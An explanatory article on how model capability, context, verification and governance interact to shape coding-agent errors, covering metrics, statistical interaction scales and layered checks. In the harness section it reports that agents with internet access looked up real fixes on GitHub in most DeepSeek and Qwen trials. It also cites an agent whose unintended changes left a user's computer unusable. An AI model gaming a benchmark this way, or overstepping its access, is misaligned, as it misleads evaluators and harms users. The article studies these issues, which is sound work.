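# How context, verification and governance change the effect of model capability on coding-agent errors

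## What are the four factors, and what counts as an agent error?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to carry out a request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the program or its tests, and returns a proposed change, which is sometimes wrong.

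How often that happens depends on the model (capability), the information the agent has to work with (context), the checks its work must pass (verification), and the limits people place on it (governance). How these four factors combine is not obvious. A better model might make good documentation and thorough tests matter less, or it might be the only model able to make full use of them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) traces much of the confusion to the fact that engineers commonly evaluate agents as models but deploy them as systems.

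### One change, from request to production

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's software team asks an agent to add a partial refund feature. The shop's code stores prices in cents, but the old payment module that issues refunds expects dollars. To refund a customer $20, the program should send the module the number 20, but the agent writes code that sends 2,000.

Context is everything the model can read while working: the request, the code, documentation, instructions and the results that tools return. Many code repositories, which store a project's files and their history, also contain a context file, often named AGENTS.md, that gives agents standing instructions. A line there about dollars and cents might have prevented the agent's mistake, but it might not have, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, Claude Code summarises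 the conversation, and Anthropic warns in the product's glossary that instructions a user gave only in conversation may not survive. The model can therefore lack a fact it was given earlier when it writes the code that depends on it.

Capability is how often a model completes tasks correctly under fixed, favourable conditions, with a clear request, the right files and working tools. When a team swaps one model for another and changes nothing else, capability is the factor that changes. A more capable model might have opened the payment module, noticed a variable called `amount_usd`, and converted the figure without being asked.

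The word "fixed" matters in that definition, because a model on its own only produces text. The software around it is the harness: the system prompt (instructions that go ahead of every conversation), the tools, the control loop and the handling of past messages. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four parts before a system earns the name:

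- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation;
- tools through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself;
- active management of what enters and leaves the model's context;
- at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions.

An "evaluation harness" is something else, the software that gives an agent test tasks and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating its harness and model together. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) adds that a harness update can change the available tools, the context or when the loop stops, while the model stays the same. Developers may then attribute the update's effects to the model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe how an agent can fail to fix a bug because the surrounding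 software does not show it all the error messages.

The harness loads the context file, runs the tests and blocks forbidden commands. It is therefore better seen as the means of applying context, verification and governance than as a fifth factor. An experiment that swaps one harness for another may change all three at once, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

In the shop example, the agent finishes and opens a pull request, which is a request to review and merge its code change. Verification is any check on the work before the team accepts it, including tests, static analysis (programs that inspect code without running it), and review by a model or a person. The shop's tests pass because they replace the real payment module with a stand-in that accepts any number. The reviewer reads a dozen changed lines, sees nothing odd and approves.

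Governance covers the rules and limits on the agent: its permissions, its isolation from other systems, the approvals it needs, and who is accountable for the result. In Claude Code, for example, a permission rule can deny an action, require a person's approval, or allow it. The harness checks deny rules first, then approval rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A sandbox separately limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, and a company can impose settings that individual developers cannot override.

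Review can involve both verification, when a reviewer reads the change, and governance, when a rule prevents anything from merging without review. Verification can also happen without governance. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, where a change can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection.

### Error, escaped error and harm

An error is work that fails its specification or breaks something that worked, whether or not anyone notices. It becomes an escaped error when it passes every check and the team then accepts it. Harm is the loss that an escaped error or an unauthorised action causes. The refund code was an error when the agent submitted it and an escaped error once the team merged it. It first caused harm when a customer asked for a refund.

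Suppose the shop lets the agent release its own merged changes, and 100 customers each claim a $20 refund before anyone notices the fault. Each customer receives $1,980 too much. The table shows the effect of changing one part of this example at a time.

| What the shop had in place | Error? | Escaped error? | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original set-up | Yes | Yes | $198,000 |
| A line in the context file, which the agent follows | No | No | None |
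| A test of the real payment amount, which runs after submission | Yes | No | None |
| A rule that the agent may release to only 1 customer in 100 until a person approves more | Yes | Yes | About $1,980 |

The release rule cuts the loss by 99%, but the agent still makes the same error and the error still escapes. The rule would look useless to a manager who counted only errors, while one who looked only at losses might conclude that the agent had become more careful.

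The test in the third row leaves the error in place only because it runs after submission. If the agent had run the same test while working, it might well have seen the failure and fixed the code first. Anthropic calls this a verification loop, in which the user gives the agent a check it can run and the agent keeps trying until the check passes. Such a loop lowers the error rate itself, so any comparison has to count errors at a fixed point, and the natural one is when the agent submits the pull request.

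An agent can also cause harm without an escaped error. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. There was no pull request, so no test or reviewer checked the changes first. They use the OECD's definitions, in which an AI "incident" is an event that leads to harm and a "hazard" is one that plausibly could. The shop's faulty refund code was a hazard before it issued its first refund.

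The definition of error is imprecise because it isn't always clear what the specification includes. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, to review agents' patches. METR gave them three main reasons for rejection: the patch does not do its job, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor. The first two reasons describe errors. Clumsy code that works is an error only if the team's standards form part of the specification. Errors are even harder to identify when a request is vague, since two competent engineers can read it differently and each call the other's version wrong.

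### What the common measures count and leave out

Errors that nobody notices leave no record, so researchers rely on stand-ins.

**Benchmark pass rate** is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes, usually on its first attempt. SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from popular Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. The pass rate measures errors under laboratory conditions, not whether a particular team's checks would have caught the failures or how much damage they would have done. The agent also can't revise its work in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally could.

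**Hidden tests**, which the agent cannot see while it works, usually decide whether a benchmark solution passes. They can be wrong in both directions. Let *e* be the true share of faulty solutions, *a* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *b* the share of faulty solutions that they accept. Then

pass rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) + *e* × *b*

With *e* at 20%, *a* at 5% and *b* at 30%, the pass rate is 82%, close to the true 80% because the two faults nearly cancel. If a better model halves the true error rate to 10%, the pass rate rises only to 88.5%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 6.5. Imperfect tests shrink the measured differences between models even when the pass rate looks about right.

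Neither fault is rare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of their tests check for details that weren't in the request, and others barely exercise the feature. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the cases where tests are too lenient into coverage gaps, where no test runs the affected code, and semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but passes even though the behaviour is only superficially right. The shop's stand-in payment module is a semantic blind spot.

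In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how lenient the hidden tests are by writing formal specifications for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, against which a computer can check a proof. Unlike a test, which tries only chosen inputs, a proof covers every input that the specification admits. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were flawed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can establish that a formal specification matches what somebody meant in plain English.

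**Revert rate** is the share of merged changes that a team later undoes. It captures escaped errors only when someone notices them and undoes the change. If the shop's developers fix the refund fault by correcting one line, the revert rate stays the same. Teams also revert sound changes, for instance when they revise a product plan. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) counts reverts as one of three kinds of corrective work, alongside bug fixes and security fixes. Comparisons with human code also depend on knowing who wrote each change. Xia and Miller identify agents' work by author names, email addresses and signatures, so an agent's unsigned work can be counted as a person's.

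**Static-analysis warnings** are easy to collect across thousands of projects, but they are only loosely related to errors. Many are false alarms. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) checked 4,805 issues raised by the tool SonarQube and kept 3,193. Most of the rest concern untidy code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), 89.3% of the issues in AI-written changes were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. The tools also miss errors that their rules don't cover. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) notes that SonarQube's free edition does not analyse C, C++ or Rust. A rule specific to one project, such as the requirement that this shop's payment module receive amounts in dollars, exists only if somebody writes it.

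**Incidents per pull request** is the measure closest to actual harm. The software-analytics company Faros uses it in its *AI Engineering Report 2026*, dividing failures in live systems by merged pull requests. If agents start putting two changes in each pull request, the ratio doubles even though each change is as safe as before. Faros says it has not yet adjusted for pull request size. The measure also counts a two-minute outage the same as a lost database. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, instead uses change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, warns against comparing such figures between very different applications, and against making them targets, because teams then learn to game them.

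### Moderators, and what capability itself changes

A moderator is a factor that changes the size of another factor's effect. In a hypothetical example, a context file cuts a weak model's errors from 30 to 20 per 100 tasks, and a strong model's from 10 to 9. Capability moderates the effect of context here, because the file prevents 10 errors with the weak model but only 1 with the strong model. Context also moderates the effect of capability, since switching to the strong model prevents 20 errors without the file but only 11 with it.

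Model capability itself changes some factors. A team that buys a faster, more capable model will probably give it more work, so reviewers receive more pull requests, spend less time on each, and miss more errors. Review time is then a mediator, which *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* defines as a variable on the causal path from a cause to its outcome. An experiment that gives reviewers ten minutes per change, whatever the model, therefore captures only part of capability's effect. It measures how many errors get past a ten-minute review, but not any extra errors reviewers miss because a model gives them more to review. Review time can also be a moderator, if careful reading helps more with one model's mistakes than with another's.

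All this bears on a practical choice. Say a team can afford a better model or better checks, but not both.

If the effects add, a given check removes the same number of escaped errors per hundred tasks whichever model wrote the code, and the team can compare prices per error removed. If they multiply, the check stops a fixed share of the errors that reach it, so it removes fewer as the model improves. If they interact, neither rule holds, and the team has to try the check with the model it means to use. A strong model might repair its work after a failed test when a weak one could not, which would make the test more useful after the upgrade. Or the strong model's few remaining errors might be ones the test cannot detect, and spending money on the test would achieve almost nothing.

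## What do the additive, product and interaction models each predict?

The choice between a better model and better checks depends on how their effects combine. In an invented example, a weak model makes an error in 40% of the changes it submits, and a strong model in 10%. The team's checks catch three quarters of each model's errors.

| | Escaped errors, no checks | Escaped errors, with checks | Points saved | Ratio | Odds ratio |
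| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 40% | 10% | 30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Strong model | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The checks lower the error rate by four times as many percentage points with the weak model as with the strong one, so capability and verification interact when the effect is measured in points. They don't interact when it is measured as a ratio, because a quarter of the errors remain in both rows. The last column uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An error rate of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The checks multiply the weak model's odds of an error by 0.17 and the strong model's by 0.23, so there is also a mild interaction in odds.

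### The three equations

Epidemiologists have argued about this for decades, because they need to know whether two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, do more harm together than separately. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the standard equations. In the example, *s* is 0 for the weak model and 1 for the strong one, *c* is 0 without checks and 1 with them, and *p* is the probability that a submitted change is an escaped error.

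- Additive: *p* = α₀ + α₁*s* + α₂*c* + α₃*sc*
- Product: log *p* = β₀ + β₁*s* + β₂*c* + β₃*sc*
- Logistic: log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = γ₀ + γ₁*s* + γ₂*c* + γ₃*sc*

The coefficients with subscript 0 describe the baseline, a weak model without checks. Those with subscript 1 give the effect of switching to the strong model, and those with subscript 2 give the effect of adding checks to the weak one. The last term, the interaction, applies only when the strong model and the checks are both present, since *sc* is otherwise zero. Deleting it gives the plain version of each statistical model.

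The plain versions make different predictions for the strong model with checks. Here, *p*₀₀ stands for the weak model without checks (0.40), *p*₁₀ for the strong model without checks (0.10), *p*₀₁ for the weak model with checks (0.10) and *p*₁₁ for the strong model with checks (0.025).

In the additive model, the upgrade and the checks each subtract 30 points, so the predicted error rate is 40 − 30 − 30 = −20%, which is impossible. The interaction term, α₃ = *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀ = 0.225, raises the prediction to 2.5%. It is positive because the upgrade and the checks together lower the error rate by 37.5 points, less than the 60-point sum of their separate reductions.

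Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the product model correctly predicts 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.025. The interaction ratio, *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ / (*p*₁₀*p*₀₁), is 1, so its logarithm, β₃, is 0.

The logistic model multiplies odds. The upgrade and the checks each cut the odds to a sixth on their own, from 2/3 to 1/9, so applying both should give odds of 1/54, or a probability of 1.8%. The true figure is 2.5%, so this model also needs an interaction term.

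The disagreement between the additive and product models isn't a quirk of these numbers. Without interaction terms, the gap between their predictions for *p*₁₁ is

product prediction − additive prediction = (*p*₀₀ − *p*₁₀)(*p*₀₀ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₀₀

The two brackets are the effects of the upgrade and of the checks. Unless one of them is zero, the additive and product predictions differ, and at most one can be right. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting because it shows only that both factors have an effect. A claim that capability and verification "interact" is therefore meaningful only if the scale is specified.

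Whether one factor increases or decreases another's effect can even depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk is 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos adds about 0.6 percentage points to the risk for non-smokers and 3.6 for smokers, so smoking increases its effect measured as a difference. But smoking decreases its effect measured as a ratio, because asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and only 4.7 for smokers.

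An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect appears on every scale. If a context file lowered a weak model's error rate and raised a strong model's, the reversal would appear in points, ratios and odds, because all three move in the same direction as the error rate. Statisticians call this a crossover, or qualitative, interaction. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other patients did better with it.

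An effect can also shrink enough to be visible on every scale without reversing. In the earlier example, a context file cut errors from 30 to 20 per 100 tasks with a weak model and from 10 to 9 with a strong one. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.90, and the odds ratios are 0.58 and 0.89.

Four factors, each on or off, give 16 combinations. A model without interactions describes them with five numbers, a baseline and one effect per factor. The full model needs 16 numbers because it adds 11 interactions, and estimating the interactions takes many more trials than estimating the main effects.

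### Which scale suits which decision

Percentage-point differences are useful for deciding where to use a scarce resource. If a team has enough reviewer time to check 100 changes, those checks will stop 30 errors from the weak model or 7.5 from the strong one. If the errors are about equally serious, the team should check the weak model's changes, even though the ratios are equal.

Comparing ratios can lead to treating the wrong group. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but giving the doses to the second group cures five extra people instead of three. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes reporting guidelines from 2007 that describe a consensus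 in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

Sometimes only ratios are available, for instance when a company says that its checks "cut errors by 75%" without giving the original rate. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) give a formula, the relative excess risk due to interaction, that still yields the direction of the interaction in points. It equals the ratio for both factors together, minus the ratio for each factor alone, plus 1, where each ratio is an error rate divided by the baseline *p*₀₀. In the example, that is 0.0625 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.5625, which is positive, like α₃. Multiplying it by the baseline of 0.40 gives α₃ itself, 0.225. Without the baseline, readers can't calculate how many errors the checks would prevent.

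Ratios are more useful for forecasting when the process works in stages. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of how developmental disorders arise, argues for the multiplicative scale when early risk factors create a vulnerable group that later factors act on. Code review also works in stages, since a check can only stop an error that the agent has already made. If a check misses a quarter of errors today, a sensible first guess is that it will also miss a quarter of the errors made by next year's model.

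However, the 2007 guidelines, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, caution that neither an additive nor a multiplicative fit points to a particular biological mechanism. In software, too, a constant ratio in a benchmark table is consistent with stages, but other processes could also produce it.

Odds are popular because a logistic model can't predict a probability below 0 or above 1. The additive and product models can, and VanderWeele and Knol note that software often fails to fit them once a researcher adds further variables. VanderWeele and Knol also cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% looked for an interaction, and only one reported it in points. However, with enough data, a logistic regression on the example would show a significant interaction between model and checks, although the checks catch the same share of both models'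 errors. This discrepancy shrinks when errors are rare, because the odds ratio is then close to the ratio of the error rates. If checks cut an error rate from 1% to 0.25%, the odds ratio is 0.248 and the ratio of the error rates is 0.25.

Odds are the natural scale for the share of *merged* changes that are faulty, which a revert rate is meant to estimate, because checks remove rejected changes from both the numerator and the denominator. Of 100 changes from the weak model, 40 are faulty. The checks reject 30 of these, so the team merges 70 changes, of which 10 (14.3%) are faulty. For the strong model, which starts with 10 faulty changes in 100, 2.5 of the 92.5 merged changes (2.7%) are faulty. The checks cut the odds of a fault to a quarter for both models, from 40:60 to 10:60 for the weak one and from 10:90 to 2.5:90 for the strong one. The faulty share, however, falls to 0.36 of its original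 value for the weak model and 0.27 for the strong one, which can look like an interaction. The same checks therefore fit the product model when faults are counted per submitted change and the logistic model when they are counted per merged change. This holds as long as the checks let every sound change through, or wrongly reject the same share of sound changes from each model.

### Why layers of checks multiply

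Most teams have more than one check. Let *e* be the error rate at submission and *m*₁ the share of errors that the first layer misses. Let *m*₂ be the share that the second layer misses *among the errors that got past the first*, and so on for *n* layers. Then

escaped error rate = *e* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. The tests miss 25 of those, and a reviewer misses 40% of the 25, so 10 errors escape. That is 1% of all changes, or 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40.

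So far this is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any set of checks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent whose plan must pass three layers of safeguards, where the probability for each layer depends on what the earlier layers established.

The chain rule becomes the product model only if the miss rates stay the same when the coding model changes. If the strong model's remaining errors are subtler, the checks might miss half of them instead of a quarter, and 5% of its changes would contain escaped errors instead of 2.5%. The chain rule would still hold, but the interaction ratio would be 2, and a forecast based on the weak model's results would be too low by the same factor.

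A second assumption, which saves work, is that the layers are independent. People measure each layer on its own, on an ordinary sample of errors, and multiply the miss rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) does this for laboratory hazards. A person who spots 80% of hazards misses 20%, and an AI system that spots 70% misses 30%, so together they should miss 20% × 30% = 6%.

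The individual miss rates don't determine the combined miss rate. It can range from 0%, if the person and the system never miss the same error, to 20%, if the system misses everything the person misses. The 6% figure falls within that range. Bensalem and colleagues use the corresponding Fréchet–Bonferroni bound for guarantees that must all hold. If three guarantees each hold with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability, however their failures overlap.

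Even this range assumes that working together changes neither party's habits. Radpour warns that the worst case is when people defer uncritically to the AI system. A person who stops looking and acts only on the system's warnings misses 30% of hazards, which is worse than having no AI system.

### Swiss cheese, with two kinds of hole

Many discussions of layered checks draw on the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In Reason (2000), *Human error*, each defence is a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident can happen only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Larouzee (2020), *Good and bad reasons*, shows that the model took about ten years to develop and that John Wreathall directly influenced it. Reason (1990), *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*,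 presents an earlier version, in which accidents occur when several causes meet, each necessary and none sufficient.

Reason's picture has no equation, and people can read it in two ways. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a critique of the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. On that reading the layers are independent, so the combined miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates.

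But Reason also describes "latent conditions", the results of earlier decisions by designers and managers. Time pressure and understaffing make mistakes more likely, while unworkable procedures and untrustworthy alarms leave lasting holes in the defences. A latent condition can put a hole in the same place in several slices. A software team under a tight deadline, for example, may write vaguer requests, skip tests and skim reviews in the same week. The holes then line up, so multiplying the slices' average failure rates underestimates how often errors get through.

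### When the layers fail together

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of a shared cause. For example, a second backup pump at a nuclear plant adds little protection if one flood can disable both pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

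Suppose a request asks for "monthly sales totals" without giving a time zone, and the agent picks the wrong one. It writes tests that use the same time zone, and a reviewer who has read only the request sees nothing wrong. For this kind of error, the tests and the review are not independent checks on the agent's work.

The usual way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures to a shared cause. Let each layer miss a share *m* of errors when tested alone, and let *w* be the fraction of those misses that come from the shared cause. With *n* similar layers,

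share of errors that every layer misses = *wm* + (1 − *wm*) × *r*ⁿ

where *r* = (*m* − *wm*) / (1 − *wm*) is each layer's miss rate on all the other errors. Say each layer misses 20 errors in 100, and half of those come from unclear requests that no layer can see through.

| Number of layers | Errors missed per 100, if independent | Errors missed per 100, with the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
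| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

Two layers let through nearly three times as many errors as independence predicts, and three let through more than twelve times as many. The third layer catches only one more of every 100 errors. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each still catches 80% of errors on its own. It shows up only in the conditional miss rate, where the second layer misses 56% of the errors that reach it instead of the 20% expected under independence. Spending the third layer's budget on clearer requests would be far more effective, because it could remove the 10 errors in every 100 that no check can detect.

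Layers can fail together without any shared defect, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and each layer misses 35%. Each layer's average miss rate is again 20%. Even if two layers work independently on every error, both will miss 6.25% of errors (the average of 0.25% and 12.25%) rather than 4%, because the first layer removes mostly obvious errors and leaves the second with a harder set.

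Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI agents. Their agents don't write code. Three different language models read saved web pages and list a chemical's official hazard statements, and the system keeps each statement that a majority reports. The formula for the whole system is

system failure rate = *v* + (1 − *v*) × Φ

where *v* is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three models fail. However many models vote, the system can't fail less often than *v*. With *v* at 5%, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle-ranked model.

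For coding teams, the counterpart to the voting step is the rule that blocks a merge when a check fails. Suppose two independent layers together miss 4% of errors, but people override the block, or it fails to work, for 5% of faulty changes. The share of errors that escape is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%. That is more than double the share that would escape if the block always worked, and adding a third reviewer wouldn't stop the 5% that get past the block.

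In the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, assuming that the models failed independently overestimated how often they would fail together. On chemicals with several hazard statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. If the failures were independent, the two weaker models should have failed together about three times, but they never did. This is weak evidence because repeated runs on the same chemical tend to fail in the same way. The middle model's failures all came from one of the seven chemicals and the worst model's from three, so even if the chemicals they failed on were unrelated, there was a 4 in 7 chance that they would not overlap.

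Still, dependence between checks can reduce missed errors as well as increase them, so a team that deliberately picks checks with different weaknesses may miss fewer errors than the simple product predicts. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, acknowledges in its guidance on common-cause failure that uncertain modelling can also overstate the problem.

### When every part has to work

Checks act as backups for each other, so an error escapes only if all of them fail. In other processes, every part has to succeed. The standard model comes from economics: Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the component that malfunctioned and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's production function,

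expected output = *k*ᵃ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*

where *k* is capital, the exponent *a* sets how strongly output responds to it, *n* is the number of tasks, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. Each *q* is the expected share of the product's value that survives one task. It can stand for a worker who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

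Small differences in skill have a large effect on overall success in such a chain. If 20 steps must all succeed, a success rate of 95% per step gives 36% overall, and 99% gives 82%. Whether real agents' runs follow this pattern has to be tested on data.

In Kremer's function, better work on one task raises the value of better work on the others, so firms with skilled workers in most jobs will pay the most for skill in the remaining one. With layers of checks, the product has the opposite consequence for the team's budget, because a better model leaves fewer errors for the checks to catch and so makes improving them less valuable.

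Context could plausibly multiply with capability, as in Kremer's model. Suppose an agent succeeds only if the necessary fact is in its context and it uses the fact correctly. Better documentation raises the chance that the fact is there from 50% to 80%. The weak model uses facts correctly 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. Documentation lifts the weak model's success rate from 30% to 48%, a gain of 18 points, and the strong model's from 45% to 72%, a gain of 27. Both success rates rise by a factor of 1.6, but the error rates fall by different factors. The weak model's error rate falls from 70% to 52%, or 0.74 of what it was, and the strong model's from 55% to 28%, or 0.51.

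The term "product model" is ambiguous because the model could multiply either error rates or success rates. If good checks cut the error rate by a fixed proportion, they remove fewer percentage points of error as models improve. But if good documentation raises the success rate by a fixed proportion, its benefit in percentage points grows as models improve.

When failures tend to occur together, a chain of steps is more likely to succeed, but redundant checks catch fewer errors. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail together, because the failures then fall on the same runs. For two checks that each miss 10% of errors, the same overlap raises the share of errors that both miss from 1% to 10%.

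### Floors and ceilings

Error rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and this alone can create interactions. The strong model in the first table had an error rate of only 10%, so no check could have lowered it by 30 points. A factor may therefore save fewer points with a better model only because there are fewer errors left to prevent. The product model has a similar problem at the upper limit. A confusing instruction can double an error rate of 40% to 80%, but it can't double one of 60%.

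Task difficulty therefore affects how large an effect looks. Suppose a tool cuts the odds of error to a quarter everywhere. On tasks that a model fails half the time, errors fall from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 percentage points. On very hard tasks they fall from 98% to about 92.5%, and on easy ones from 2% to 0.5%. If one model finds a benchmark moderately hard and another finds it easy, the tool will seem to help the first far more, and an unwary reader will attribute that to something in the models.

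Faulty grading raises the floor. If *a* is once more the share of correct solutions that hidden tests reject, and *b* the share of faulty ones that they accept, the measured failure rate is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *e*

so it can't drop below *a* even if the agent never makes a mistake. Take *a* as 5% and *b* as 30%, and suppose a context file truly halves each model's errors, from 40% to 20% for the weak model and from 10% to 5% for the strong one. The measured rates fall from 31% to 18% and from 11.5% to 8.25%. The ratios are 0.58 and 0.72, so the file seems to do proportionally less for the strong model when it does exactly the same for both.

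Differences in points are distorted less because they all shrink by the same factor, here 0.65. The file's measured reductions of 13 and 3.25 points therefore keep the true four-to-one proportion. A study that reports that the *ratio* weakens on a strong model first has to show how often its tests reject correct work.

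## Does the harness matter less as models improve?

Comparing whole harnesses across models is only a crude first test of how capability combines with context, checks and limits, because a new harness can change all three at once. Some engineers expect harnesses to matter less as models improve, because a harness mainly makes up for things that weak models do badly, such as keeping to a plan or recovering from a failed command. Others think that a harness suits some models better than others and that there is no general trend.

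### Evidence that the gap is closing

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) from 19 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The agents used eight harnesses and 14 models in total, and most attempted all 500 tasks.

Two agents agree on a task if both solve it or both fail. Agents that used the same model in different harnesses agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85–88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents that used different models in the same harness agreed on only 47–88%. The difference in pass rate between harnesses also shrank with newer models. The open-source harness OpenHands beat another, SWE-agent, by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between harnesses was 0.9 points.

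Agreement grows partly because two agents that each solve most tasks will often agree by chance. Based on their pass rates, chance alone would produce 49% agreement for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet pair and 67% for the Claude Opus 4.5 pair. But agreement beyond chance also rose, from 43% of the maximum possible for the older model to 79% for the newer one, so the convergence looks real.

The shrinking gap in pass rates is weaker evidence. The 0.9-point gap is between OpenHands and a harness from the company Sonar, not between OpenHands and SWE-agent. The 3.8-point figure excludes EPAM-AI's harness, which scored 10.2 points higher than SWE-agent with the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are leaderboard entries with one run per agent, and the entrants chose which model to pair with which harness.

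*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. Each model was paired with both mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works through shell commands, and OpenCode, a full product with many more components. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max.

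With the DeepSeek models, the benefit of OpenCode instead rose and then fell as the models got stronger. It helped the weakest model little and the middle ones more, but with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two harnesses scored nearly the same, at 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly good to use a complex harness at all, while a very good one can solve many of the same tasks without it.

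The trend reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch, only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 51.68 on the full benchmark with OpenCode and 42.88 with mini-SWE-agent, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 2.67 on bug fixes. As models improve, the harness may therefore matter less on tasks they have mastered and more on tasks they have only just become able to do.

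### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

Interpreting any of these gaps requires knowing how much scores vary when the harness stays the same. A model's output is partly random, so an agent can fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which scores varied by up to 6 points across ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified. As a baseline, their own study runs the same model on the same tasks in the same harness a second time.

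The study ran seven models, including two small Qwen models and Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. It dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public web service and split the rest into the 45 hardest and 447 others. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted the other 447. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs that allowed it, they looked up the real fix on GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials.

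No harness was consistently best. On the hard set, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. On the large set, each pair of harnesses was compared on each of four models. In eight of these 12 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval for the difference was within ±5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

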